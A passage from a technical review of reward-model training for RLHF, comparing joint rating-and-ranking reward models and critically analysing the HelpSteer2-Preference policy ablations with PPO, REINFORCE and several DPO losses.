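GPT-4o also compared the policies' answers to 500 prompts. With 40,000 preference pairs, it preferred the answer from the policy trained on the joint model's ranking score 75.7% of the time, and the answer from the plain ranking model's policy 23.8% of the time. With 400,000 pairs, the figures were 71.3% and 28.0%. These differences are far too large to be due to sampling error.

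The PPO runs used no KL penalty, and the plain ranking model might have declined less with one.

#### What the ratings contribute

The benefit seems to come from training on ratings, which improves the shared network and therefore the ranking score, rather than from adding attribute scores to the final reward. The joint model's ranking score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse than the plain ranking model in best-of-n with Gemma and Skywork pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the weakness of the attribute model.

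Their theoretical explanation is that a high ranking score guarantees a reasonable average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c · ranking score − ε

c and ε are constants, and ε is unrelated to the pairwise error. The proof covers only the two linear heads and takes the hidden states as given. It would apply equally if a developer trained the network on preferences alone and fitted the attribute head afterwards, so it can't explain why joint training improves the network. The guarantee also has no practical value if ε is large.

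As in the accuracy tests, the joint models had extra ratings to learn from, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the regression loss either. A fairer test would turn those ratings into preference pairs and train a ranking model on these and the original pairs.

### The aligned models in HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to demonstrate their reward model. In an appendix ablation, they replaced that reward model with Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, an older regression model. They also trained policies with DPO, which applies a ranking loss to the policy's own probabilities.

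Language models judged the trained models' answers on three tests. MT Bench gives scores from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard compare the answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
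| PPO, older regression model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, new ranking model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, new ranking model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| DPO, plain loss | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| DPO, plain loss, pairs made from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 | 1,609 |

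With PPO, the policy trained with the new ranking model scored 5.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and 9.3 points higher on Arena Hard than the policy trained with the older regression model. The regression model's policy scored below the starting model on Arena Hard. The two policies scored almost the same on MT Bench, but Wang and colleagues also used that test to choose checkpoints.

The ablation can't show that ranking is better than regression for training policies, because the reward models differed in more than their loss. The regression model started from an older Llama model, learned only from ratings and scored 88.8 on RewardBench, while the ranking model started as a regression model and scored 94.1. The policies' training also differed, since a second round of PPO helped with the ranking model but not with the regression model. Wang and colleagues more reasonably present the result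 as evidence for their preference data.

The three DPO runs on the same preference data come closer to changing only the loss. Each had its own search over learning rates and KL penalties. Their AlpacaEval results differ by at most 0.7 points, with standard errors of about 1.7, and their Arena Hard results differ by at most 0.3. Wang and colleagues judge the scaled loss best, but it leads mainly on MT Bench, where it scores 0.08 points higher than the plain loss. The runs therefore give no good evidence that the form of the ranking loss affected the policy. However, DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so the choice of loss could still matter more in ordinary RLHF.

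Changing the labels had a larger effect. The model trained with the plain DPO loss scored 7.8 points lower on AlpacaEval and 5.1 points lower on Arena Hard when the pairs came from helpfulness ratings instead of direct comparisons.

The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered even more. REINFORCE is a simpler policy gradient method than PPO, and the version used here samples four answers per prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three. With the same reward model, the model trained with REINFORCE scored 26.4 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with PPO. Its answers were also about a fifth longer, which may account for part of the gain, but it also led by 13.8 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval.

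Li and colleagues' test of optimal transport suggests that the loss can affect the policy, though the training labels were simulated and a close variant of the loss performed much worse. Sun and colleagues' comparison of losses used best-of-500 selection and did not train a policy.

A developer who compares losses through reinforcement learning has to account for the spread of the scores. If every reward model is used with the same β, a loss may perform best only because the scale of its scores happens to suit that β. Tuning β separately for each reward model, or first rescaling the scores to have equal variance on the policy's answers, would remove much of this advantage.
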